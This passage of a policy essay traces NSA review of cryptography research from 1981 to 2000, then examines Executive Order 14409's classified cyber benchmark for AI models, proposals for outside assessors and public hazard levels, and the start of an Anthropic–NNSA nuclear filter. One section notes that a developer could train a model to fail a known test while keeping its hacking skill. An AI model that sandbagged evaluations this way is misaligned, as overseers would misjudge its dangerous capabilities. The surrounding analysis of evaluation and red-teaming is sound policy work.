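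- Note when each manuscript arrived, when the author got an answer, and how many people already had a copy.
- Separate requests for rewording from requests for cuts, delays or complete withdrawal, and note whether the author heard the reason.
- Before publication, write down what harm the reviewer expects, how likely it is and by what date it should be visible.
- Follow each withdrawn result until somebody else publishes it. The interval shows how much time the objection gained.
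- Read a sample of published papers that never went through review, and count those that would have drawn an objection. Reread some approved papers too, to find dangers that the first reviewer missed.
- Ask a professional society to survey researchers anonymously about topics they have dropped, and compare grant proposals with those in neighbouring fields.

The written forecasts would have to stay secret, but they would answer part of Schwartz's objection that nobody can trace the effects of a paper. Outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign government has adopted a published method, but the NSA sometimes could because it was trying to read that government's messages. A cleared inspector could compare the NSA's forecasts with what its codebreakers later found, and the agency could publish how many came true without naming a paper or a country.

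## How the cryptography arrangement broke down

The voluntary review suited the conditions of 1981. A few dozen researchers, most of them American, published in the same journals and spoke at the same conferences. Few businesses wanted their results, and enough researchers trusted the NSA with their papers. By 2000 these conditions had disappeared or badly weakened. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that an "explosion" of uses for cryptography had caused the review to break down, but growing demand was only one of the reasons.

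The arrangement could fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It could decay, as authors stopped submitting papers although the rules stayed the same, or it could be defeated, if Congress, a court or the White House reversed the government's policy. People at the time could follow defeats in statutes and published regulations, but they needed regular counts of submissions to detect decay, and the last known count dates from January 1988.

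### How long authors kept sending papers

That count was more than 500 papers, so the review had not decayed by then. Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994), writing as a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* that the "two-year experiment" was still running in June 1994 and that academics did not feel imposed upon. One of the panel's ten members, Clinton Brooks, was an assistant to the NSA's director and could have found out whether researchers were still submitting papers.

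In 1996 the National Research Council said the review was still in effect, but it cited this panel, so its statement adds little independent evidence. Inman's contrary recollection came much later, and he had left the agency in 1981, so the 1994 report is more reliable on the dates.

Neither report gave a number of papers, however. Submissions most likely dwindled some time after 1989, and nobody announced an end to the arrangement.

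### Congress takes civilian standards from the NSA

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA's director authority over security standards for government computers holding "sensitive but not classified" information. In the mid-1980s the agency also announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote classified hardware that did not work with DES. Banks that had built their systems around DES worried about the cost of switching.

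Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for setting civilian standards and left the NSA as an adviser. A House report on the bill, quoted by Landau and colleagues, said the NSA had repeatedly tried to stop academic work on codes or control it through "funding it, pre-publication reviews or other methods".

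The Study Group had designed the review as an alternative to government control, but six years later the House cited prepublication review as a form of it. Researchers were still sending the NSA their papers, but the agency had lost the trust of bankers and members of Congress, who had taken no part in the Study Group's talks.

### The secrecy order on Shamir, Feige and Fiat

The review also depended on the leading authors being American or working in the United States. Adi Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, who received a secrecy order on their identification method in 1987, were Israelis who had developed it in Israel with Israeli money.

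Their method let people prove who they were without revealing a secret. In a simplified example, a card company publishes 77, the product of two primes that it keeps secret. A customer chooses the secret number 10 and publishes 23, the remainder from dividing 10² by 77. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, 5, and sends the shop its square, 25. The shop then asks at random for either the random number (5) or the random number times the secret (50).

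The shop can check either answer using only public numbers. The square of 5 is 25, and 50² and 25 × 23 both leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 77. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two questions, and so has a one-in-two chance of failing each round. The chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The shop never learns the secret, because the customer uses a new random number each round and never answers both questions about it. With primes of about 75 digits, finding the secret from the published number would be as hard as factoring.

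The three applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. According to Landau, the phrase "potential military applications" in the application obliged the Patent Office to show it to the defence agencies. The office had six months to impose secrecy, and did so at the Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline.

By then the researchers had presented the work at conferences in Berkeley and Santa Barbara, and they were mailing an abstract to people who asked. Outerbridge (1987), in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, shared the letter, dated 20 August 1986, that had come with his copy, and urged other readers to request their own. He also reposted an Associated Press interview in which Shamir explained his surprise at the order: "I was born in Israel, raised in Israel and educated in Israel."

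The order obliged the organisers of a conference in New York to destroy the copies they had sent to referees. The Patent Office withdrew the order within two days of researchers' calls to the NSA, officially because the inventors were not American citizens. Landau does not date the withdrawal, and the Associated Press story printed in a Toronto newspaper on 25 February did not mention a withdrawal. Shamir received official notice only after about six weeks. On 26 May he gave his talk to about 300 computer scientists.

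The case showed that the government could no longer rely on American dominance of the field. A secrecy order could threaten the Americans who had heard about the method, but it could not keep a discovery made in Israel from the rest of the world. Researchers' trust in the NSA survived, and probably grew, because they believed the agency had helped. The agency also had little to lose by helping, since a method for proving identity does not hide anyone's messages.

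### Merkle's ciphers and Gilmore's posting

Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented for them at Cornell in 1977, was working for Xerox in Palo Alto by 1989. He had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, to run quickly in software. DES was suited to special chips, and Merkle estimated that in software it ran five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His method could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation and allowed keys of up to 512 bits. Anyone with a computer could therefore have strong encryption without buying special equipment, and software was much harder to stop at a border than hardware.

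John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, already knew of the work. On 28 June 1989 he passed on rumours about it to an online discussion group in *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems* (Gilmore, 1989). On 13 July he wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) that Merkle had telephoned that day to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal.

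Gilmore had a copy, which he said Xerox had distributed for months without conditions. He offered to sell copies by mail for $10 each. The export rules exempted published information that anyone could buy, so he argued that his offer made the paper legal to send abroad. About 22 minutes later he posted the text itself. According to Markoff, it went to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

Accounts of why Xerox withheld the paper differ. Gilmore wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of the company if the paper appeared. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, called it a business decision that "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". Gilmore's version was second-hand, but Xerox confirmed that NSA officials had asked it not to publish.

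Whatever the reason, Xerox had done what the NSA wanted, and the paper came out anyway. The review relied on papers reaching the public through their authors and journals. Once readers could publish to thousands of computers, anyone with a copy could release a paper against its author's wishes. Merkle wrote to the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, but he could not recall the paper. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

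An agreement between Xerox and the NSA could no longer keep a paper private, even though authors were still cooperating and officials had not changed the policy.

### PGP and the export investigation

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He rushed the release because a Senate bill proposed that makers of secure communications equipment should ensure the government could read the messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the arms-export law. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

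PGP showed that cryptography was no longer a small field. The NSA could reach academic cryptographers through their professional societies, but Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, was not an academic and had no new theory to submit. He had turned RSA, a method published in the 1970s, into a tool that ordinary computer owners could use. Reviewing new papers could not prevent people from writing software like this, and the number of people able to write it was growing with the number of programmers.

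In the message *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, Patti (2026) credited Davida with protecting research on codes, Hellman with protecting discussion of it, and Zimmermann with protecting the distribution of software. The claim about Zimmermann is too strong legally, because his case never reached a court and set no precedent. It has some merit in practice, since people kept copying PGP throughout the investigation.

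### The Clipper chip

Commercial demand was growing too. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryption device that used DES, the first from a major corporation for the mass market. The Justice Department feared that such devices would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which contained a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The chip worked as follows:

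1. Two telephones agree on an 80-bit key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypts that key with a permanent key of its own and sends the result, together with its identity number, ahead of the conversation.
3. The government holds a copy of each chip's permanent key in two parts, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Recovering the key takes both parts.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and send the recording to the FBI, which reads the chip's identity number and asks for both parts of its key.
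5. The FBI combines the parts, recovers the key for the call and decrypts the conversation. The same permanent key also unlocks every other call made with that chip.

An 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key, so Clipper offered much better protection than DES against everyone except the government. Supporters added that nobody had to use it, and that its electronic records would make illegal wiretaps easier to discover.

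Opponents replied that a system in which the government held every key was not private. They also doubted that it would stay voluntary, because criminals could choose another product and the government would eventually ban the alternatives. Landau and colleagues pointed out that the plan could preserve police access to calls only by displacing competing systems. AT&T had already withdrawn its DES telephone after the government approached the company, and was selling Clipper models along with others that used its own ciphers.

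The evidence that police needed Clipper was thin. In March 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress about 91 recent court orders for surveillance that agencies could not fully carry out. Clipper would not have solved at least 59 of the problems, which involved cellular telephones or features such as call forwarding.

Almost all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Later that year Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could send a false version of the block of data meant for the police, and the receiving chip would accept it. The method needed a lot of computation beforehand and was more practical for email than for telephone calls.

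Opposition had also become organised. The New York Times' *Battle of the Clipper Chip* (1994) described 50 activists meeting in Mountain View, California, to plot against the government. They belonged to the Cypherpunks, a loose group that Gilmore had helped to found.

Clipper did the most damage to trust. Throughout 1994 the administration assured the public that it had no plans for domestic controls on encryption. Such plans later came to light, according to *1994*, part of an essay by Abelson, Fischer and Costello for an MIT course. Davida had predicted in 1981 that officials would use a voluntary arrangement as a step towards a compulsory one, and people who agreed with him now had documents to cite.

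The defeat of the Clipper standard was foreseeable from the public comments of 1993, before the government adopted it. Few customers outside government bought Clipper devices, and by 1995 the administration was drafting rules for other systems that would let third parties recover the keys. NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until 2015.

### The National Research Council's 1996 report

Officials could still argue that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets. The Study Group had accepted a need for restrictions without being able to verify it, and the SRI study of 1981 had left out the effects on intelligence. In May 1996, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (Dam and Lin, 1996) presented the findings of a National Research Council committee. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members held security clearances and could hear the classified case.

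The committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that companies should be able to easily export products using 56-bit DES. It also found that people could debate the policy without classified information. Decius (1996) recorded the same points in notes on a talk that November by Herbert Lin, the study's director. Lin acknowledged that criminals would use encryption to avoid surveillance, but thought it also helped police by preventing crime.

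The report weakened the claim that outsiders should trust the NSA because only the agency knew the facts, but that autumn the administration still wanted companies to build products whose keys the authorities could recover.

### Relaxing the export rules, 1996 to 2000

Export limits affected Americans because software companies preferred to sell one version of a product worldwide. If the foreign version had to use weak encryption, the domestic one often did too. Small differences in the permitted key length had large effects.

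| Key length | Where it applied | Number of keys compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | The longest key that most software could have in 1996 without falling under the arms-export rules | 1 |
| 56 bits | DES | 65,536 |
| 64 bits | Software with recoverable keys, under draft export rules of 1995 | About 17 million |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | About 1.1 trillion |

In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. At the same rate, a 56-bit key, the length DES used, would have taken more than 1,400 years. But Merkle's 1989 paper had quoted a government expert's prediction that DES would remain useful only until the late 1990s, and the prediction proved accurate. In July 1998 a project led by Gilmore at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key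 in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

The government had reasons for caution. Lethin's notes in *Admiral Inman* (1994) record Inman telling an MIT class that French intelligence had revealed a Soviet "shopping list" of Western technology. The notes put this in the mid-1980s, but Lethin warned that they probably contained mistakes, and France had begun sharing such material in 1981. The NSA also argued that the rules did less harm than critics said. In written answers dated 10 June 1992, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), it said that it approved over 90% of the encryption products referred to it for export licences and knew of no American firm that the rules had stopped from using encryption at home or in its foreign subsidiaries.

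The approval rate has the same weakness as the low objection rate in the paper reviews, because companies that expected a refusal had little reason to apply. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reports that by then Microsoft and other companies were pressing to sell their strongest products abroad, while the NSA and the FBI argued publicly for limits.

The government gave way in stages:

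- **November 1996.** President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export list. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop versions with recoverable keys.
- **September 1998.** The administration announced that it would drop that promise for 56-bit products and allow stronger encryption for customers such as banks, insurers and online merchants.
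- **January 2000.** New rules let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

These rules, which were published in the *Federal Register*, are the clearest case of a control being defeated. Several pressures arrived close together, including the DES-cracking machine and the 1999 ruling for Daniel Bernstein, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Banks and online merchants got strong encryption before the general public did, which suggests that commercial demand was important.

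Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. American firms still led the market in 1997, but foreign programmers had the published research and could sell products that American firms could not. Part of the NSA had also changed its position. According to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency supported looser export rules in the late 1990s, and its defensive branch quietly worked to make domestic networks more secure.

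### What the NSA kept and what delay was worth

The NSA kept much of its influence over standards. In 1989 it signed a memorandum with NIST on how to carry out the Computer Security Act. A working group with three members from each agency would examine security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could refer the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could go as far as the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was settled.

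The NSA told Abernathy that the memorandum gave it no veto, which was formally true. But the memorandum guaranteed that the agency could see proposals before publication and delay them. Academics had refused to grant the agency either power in 1981.

NIST's standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic document, soon tested the arrangement. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) reports that NIST proposed the standard in August 1991 and that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility asked for the government's records that same month. The NSA had designed the signature method. Companies including Apple and Microsoft had already bought RSA's signature technology, but RSA could also encrypt messages, and the government wanted a standard that could not.

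The first version of the signature standard fixed the key at 512 bits, which critics thought barely secure. NIST raised the limit to 1,024 bits before adopting the standard in May 1994. Public criticism changed the key length, but the NSA still got a signature standard that did not spread encryption. This mattered because companies hesitate to use methods outside the official standards, as Corrigan-Gibbs explains.

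This influence lost the agency trust. In 1992 it was still telling Abernathy that it had never tried to weaken DES, although it had pressed IBM for a shorter key. The Associated Press' *NSA has long role as top US locksmith, lock picker* (2013) described the earlier dispute over signatures after new disclosures that the NSA had deliberately weakened internet encryption.

The NSA also kept its classified research and could still recruit from universities. *CRYPTOLOG 126*, a 1994 issue of the agency's internal journal, praised a summer programme that since 1990 had brought in exceptional young mathematicians for up to 12 weeks. It credited them with "surprisingly effective operational solutions to very hard problems". Because it could attract such people, the NSA could stay ahead in some areas without stopping every outside paper.

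The delay in the spread of strong encryption probably did have value for intelligence. More than 22 years passed between the first public description of RSA and the export rules of January 2000, and for most of that time ordinary products used weak encryption or none. The voluntary review contributed little to this delay, because public-key cryptography was in print before the review began, and by 1984 only three authors were known to have withdrawn papers. Low demand kept most traffic unprotected in the early years, as Inman said. When demand rose in the 1990s, export limits and standards became the main causes of delay.

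The delay did harm even after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the weak keys that programmers had added in the 1990s to comply with the export limits.

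## Defining which AI models are dangerous

When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers, it had to tell researchers which subjects it wanted to see so that they would know what to send. Executive Order 14409 gives AI developers less information. The NSA's director decides how good at hacking a model must be before the government wants to see it early, and both the test and the threshold are classified.

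### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to the text that the White House published, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. **Testing.** Officials build and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score. One task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it.
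2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. **Results.** Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. **Enquiry.** A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
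5. **Early access.** The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
6. **Partners.** The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

The test covers only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

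The 30 days cover the period before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models to defend themselves.

The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director immediately after describing the threshold, but then says that developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies. Officials must consult NIST, the civilian standards agency, about the process as a whole, but the order does not list it among those the director consults about the threshold. For this test, the order roughly reverses the roles that Congress gave NIST and the NSA in 1987.

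Developers can choose whether to share a model but not whether it gets the label, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, noted in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In practice, however, the NSA cannot test a model it does not have, so an unreleased model is unlikely to get the label unless its developer cooperates. Once the model is on sale, the agency can test it as any customer could.

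The order says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, but under Section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer who thought officials were running a licensing system anyway would therefore need another legal basis to sue, such as the First Amendment.

### The 90-day draft and the unpublished framework

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argued that the change was probably good, because 90 days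 was longer than a product cycle.

The shorter period makes the definition more important. Testers have only 30 days of the access companies agreed to give, and if the threshold were too low, they would waste much of it on models that pose little danger.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework for working with developers was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, The Next Web reported, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. The order required officials to classify the benchmark but did not require them to classify the framework. The same official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

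The one provision that did become public states that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An NSA label would therefore not restrict an already public open-weight model under the framework, although other laws might.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

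### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, tried to get the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), dated 7 August, the group asked the Commerce Department for the complete framework within 20 working days. It also sent requests to the Treasury and two White House offices, and on 1 September it sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

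Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for deciding who gets access to a model. The group says it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and it did not sue the NSA. Even if the group won everything it asks for, a developer would not know how capable a model had to be to count as covered.

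Protect Democracy argued that it needed the documents quickly because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each release meant another decision under rules the public could not read. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) therefore asked the court to order the agencies to process the requests faster. California state senator Josh Becker was among those who filed supporting declarations, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

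According to the complaint, favouritism is a danger that the public cannot rule out. In its example, after the Commerce Department's export letter of 12 June to Anthropic, the government at first allowed only selected "trusted partners" to use one of the company's models again. It did not name the partners or explain how it had chosen them. A company left off the list had no way to find out why, though this does not show that officials favoured anyone.

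The administration's case for withholding the framework is weak, because publishing rules about deadlines and confidentiality would not help anyone hack. Withholding it also gives the companies that commented on the draft an advantage, since they know more about the rules than their competitors do. If officials changed the terms for one company, its competitors would have no published version to compare them with.

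### Reasons to keep the test secret

The arguments for classifying the benchmark itself are much better. A realistic test of hacking needs realistic targets, and the NSA's staff may know of flaws that nobody has repaired. If the agency published tasks based on those flaws, attackers could exploit the flaws immediately. Even a list of the skills tested would show attackers which methods the agency worries about most.

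The tasks might also reveal what the NSA can do, the same worry that kept David Boak from saying whether the agency could break DES. A published benchmark would show the limits of the agency's skill if it included only problems that the agency's experts had solved.

Developers could also cheat on a published test. On most benchmarks, a company can raise its model's score by training it on the questions. Under the order, a company in a hurry to release a model would want a low score. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while keeping most of its hacking ability. Another company might want a high score because the covered label could advertise its model to customers as powerful, as Inman thought the dispute over secrecy had advertised Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler.

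These arguments apply mainly to the tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which criticises the framework's secrecy, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. The risks and benefits of publication differ a good deal from one part of the system to another:

| What officials could publish | Risk | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks and their solutions | High, because attackers could copy them and developers could train on them | Whether the test measures real hacking ability |
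| The scoring method and threshold | Moderate, because a developer could aim just below the line | Whether a model is likely to be covered |
| The procedure and terms for developers | Low | Whether every company gets the same terms |
| The criteria for trusted partners | Low | Whether officials favour particular companies |
| Yearly counts of models tested and covered | Low | Whether the threshold catches almost everything or almost nothing |

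### What a developer cannot find out

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the threshold, and that the criteria would not go through the public comment period usual for federal standards. To find out, a developer has to tell the government about an unreleased model. Large companies already deal with the NSA and may employ people with security clearances, but a small developer might have nobody who could lawfully hear an explanation of the result.

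Cryptographers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when NSA staff would not tell Martin Hellman which topics to avoid.

Mistakes are also harder to correct when the test is secret. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run should not be covered, but by luck it would solve 50 or more about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, the chance of that mistake falls to about 2.5%. To tell whether a result was close enough to challenge, a developer would need to know the number of tasks and the model's score, not only that the model was covered.

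The scoring method matters as much as the threshold. A model that succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten will usually fail if testers allow a single attempt, but it will pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they allow ten independent attempts and count any success. The second method may be more realistic, since attackers can often keep trying. By switching to it, officials could greatly increase the number of covered models without changing the tasks or the threshold. They could publish their scoring method without revealing the tasks.

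Developers are also unlikely to report mistakes that benefit them. A company has a reason to complain if the NSA wrongly labels its model as covered, because the mistake could delay the release by up to 30 days. It has no reason to object if the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, because it can release the model sooner, so someone other than the developer has to look for those errors.

### The October 2026 proposal for outside assessors

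The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) recommends two improvements to the order. It interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with "no outside validation".

The federation first recommended that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledged that an extra assessor would take time and money, but it thought both were manageable.

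The assessors could catch technical mistakes, including models that the NSA had wrongly cleared. They would be less independent of the agency than of the companies, because the NSA belongs to the department that sponsors them. They would also have no vote, and Inman overruled even two of the NSA's own directorates to keep Nicolai's scrambler secret. To have more influence, the assessors would need to send their disagreements in writing to a body outside the Pentagon, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

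The federation also wanted NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company could see whether it qualified and complain if officials turned it down. This would address much of the worry about favouritism at little risk to security. A developer could not learn from either recommendation where the threshold lies.

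### The November 2026 proposal for public hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, went further. It names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell who would support it in Congress. It mainly proposes a scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each level. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems as well as cyberattacks, and officials would test it against real incidents.

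The paper models its approach on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each of the four biosafety levels has its own rules for equipment and working practices. A laboratory director can look up a microbe's level before ordering it. An AI developer could use a similar scale to plan safeguards before training began, which a secret threshold does not allow.

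The comparison with microbes has limits because an AI model can become better at hacking when someone gives it new tools or extra training. Officials would have to say which tools a model should have during the test and reconsider its level after each major upgrade.

Six months is also very little time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI proposal because it relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist" and would take years to develop. The objection is weaker for cyber abilities, since the NSA should already have a working test, than for loss of control, for which the institute thought even the measurements were missing. Officials could publish the cyber levels first and add the others later.

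The paper's other main idea was to station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. They could find models that a short test had wrongly rated as safe. But Executive Order 14409 does not claim the powers over companies that examiners would need, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law.

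### Definitions based on harm or computing power

A law could also define the harm it is meant to prevent and leave the technical tests to others. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone can read and criticise those figures. But a developer still has to estimate whether a model's ability to find software flaws could lead to losses on that scale, and experts might disagree in good faith.

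Tech Policy Press suggested a compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but officials publish a simple screen, based on either ability or computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text, so a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the public screen were set at 10²⁶ operations, the model's developer would know to contact the government.

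Computing power is a crude measure of danger. A screen based on it could miss a small model trained mainly on hacking and flag a large one trained mainly to translate. The screen would work best for deciding which developers should ask for the classified test, with an extra rule for smaller models built for cyber work. It would remove most of the uncertainty for developers without revealing any of the test's tasks.

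### The choices left to make

The 1981 review of cryptography papers gave authors more than the 2026 order gives developers. The table compares them with the November proposal.

| | 1981 review | Executive Order 14409 | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the definition? | The NSA, after consulting technical societies | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | NIST, national laboratories and several agencies |
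| Who may see it? | Researchers whom the NSA invites to send papers | Officials, with assessments shared "as appropriate" | Everyone |
| Who hears an appeal? | A panel of five, which can only advise | The order names nobody | The proposal names nobody |
| When does it change? | The whole procedure was a two-year trial | The order sets no date | First version within six months, with no later date |

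AI companies already write their own definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers that include cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind (2025) publishes the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Companies know their models best but lose money when a strict definition delays a release. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) therefore urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards.

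Within the government, the NSA knows the most about hacking, and NIST has more experience writing public standards. A joint decision would use the expertise of both. Moving the job to a civilian agency would not guarantee independence, however. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

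A threshold for dangerous models could be partly published or shown only to selected people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic published general thresholds for dangerous weapons knowledge but shared its detailed list of worrying abilities only with selected bodies, such as a government AI safety institute. The NSA could similarly let cleared employees at each developer see the threshold and their own model's results. Those employees could check for mistakes, which the Study Group's uncleared members could not do, but they could not explain the evidence to most of their colleagues.

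General principles are easier to publish than test questions. In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included principles for grading AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in the country's rules.

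**Who can appeal.** The unpublished framework may include an appeal, but the order does not guarantee developers one. The 1981 panel, whose members were to hold clearances, is a reasonable template. A panel for AI models would have to decide within days, since an appeal that outlasted the 30-day preview would be useless. It should also hear from outside assessors who think the NSA has wrongly cleared a model.

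Published definitions can also change without notice. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of developers' safety frameworks to find undisclosed changes. In one framework, the developer first promised to discuss possible improvements every six months and later promised to do so at least every twelve. A dated public notice of each revision would let outsiders see when the rules had changed, even if part of the new text stayed secret.

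The threshold needs regular revision because AI models are improving quickly. If the NSA kept the August 2026 threshold, it would review a growing share of new models, eventually including ordinary products. If it raised the threshold just to keep the number of reviews manageable, it would stop reviewing models that it had recently considered dangerous.

A better reason to raise the threshold would be that an open-weight model with the same abilities is already available, because delaying another would then protect very little. Defence agencies followed a similar rule in 1979, when they withdrew secrecy orders on inventions already in print. Officials could check for such models every three months and let the threshold lapse if nobody renewed it. Without an expiry date, the definition could become like the secrecy orders of the Cold War, which needed no annual review for 27 years.

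## Filtering dangerous requests: the nuclear classifier

Officials can take weeks to decide whether one model passes the NSA's classified threshold, but a hazard filter has to classify conversations as they happen. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA shows how an agency can share enough knowledge for a company to build such a filter while keeping the rest secret.

### From secret tests to a list that Anthropic could read

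Power stations, hospitals and weapons laboratories all use the same nuclear physics, so a filter that flagged the whole subject would mostly catch students and engineers. Governments classify much of the knowledge needed to identify the dangerous part. A company that explored the subject without the government might also face legal problems under the Atomic Energy Act. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post on how the act might apply to AI, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. Phillips used only public information, but the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

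The NNSA therefore tested the models itself. In April 2024 its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (attacking it to find its weaknesses) in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in one. The pilot ran until February 2025 and included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders do not know how much these models could help with weapons.

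After a year of tests, the two sides started to build a filter. Anthropic described the work in a technical post:

1. **Indicators.** NNSA staff drew on their tests to write a list of signs that separate talk about developing weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
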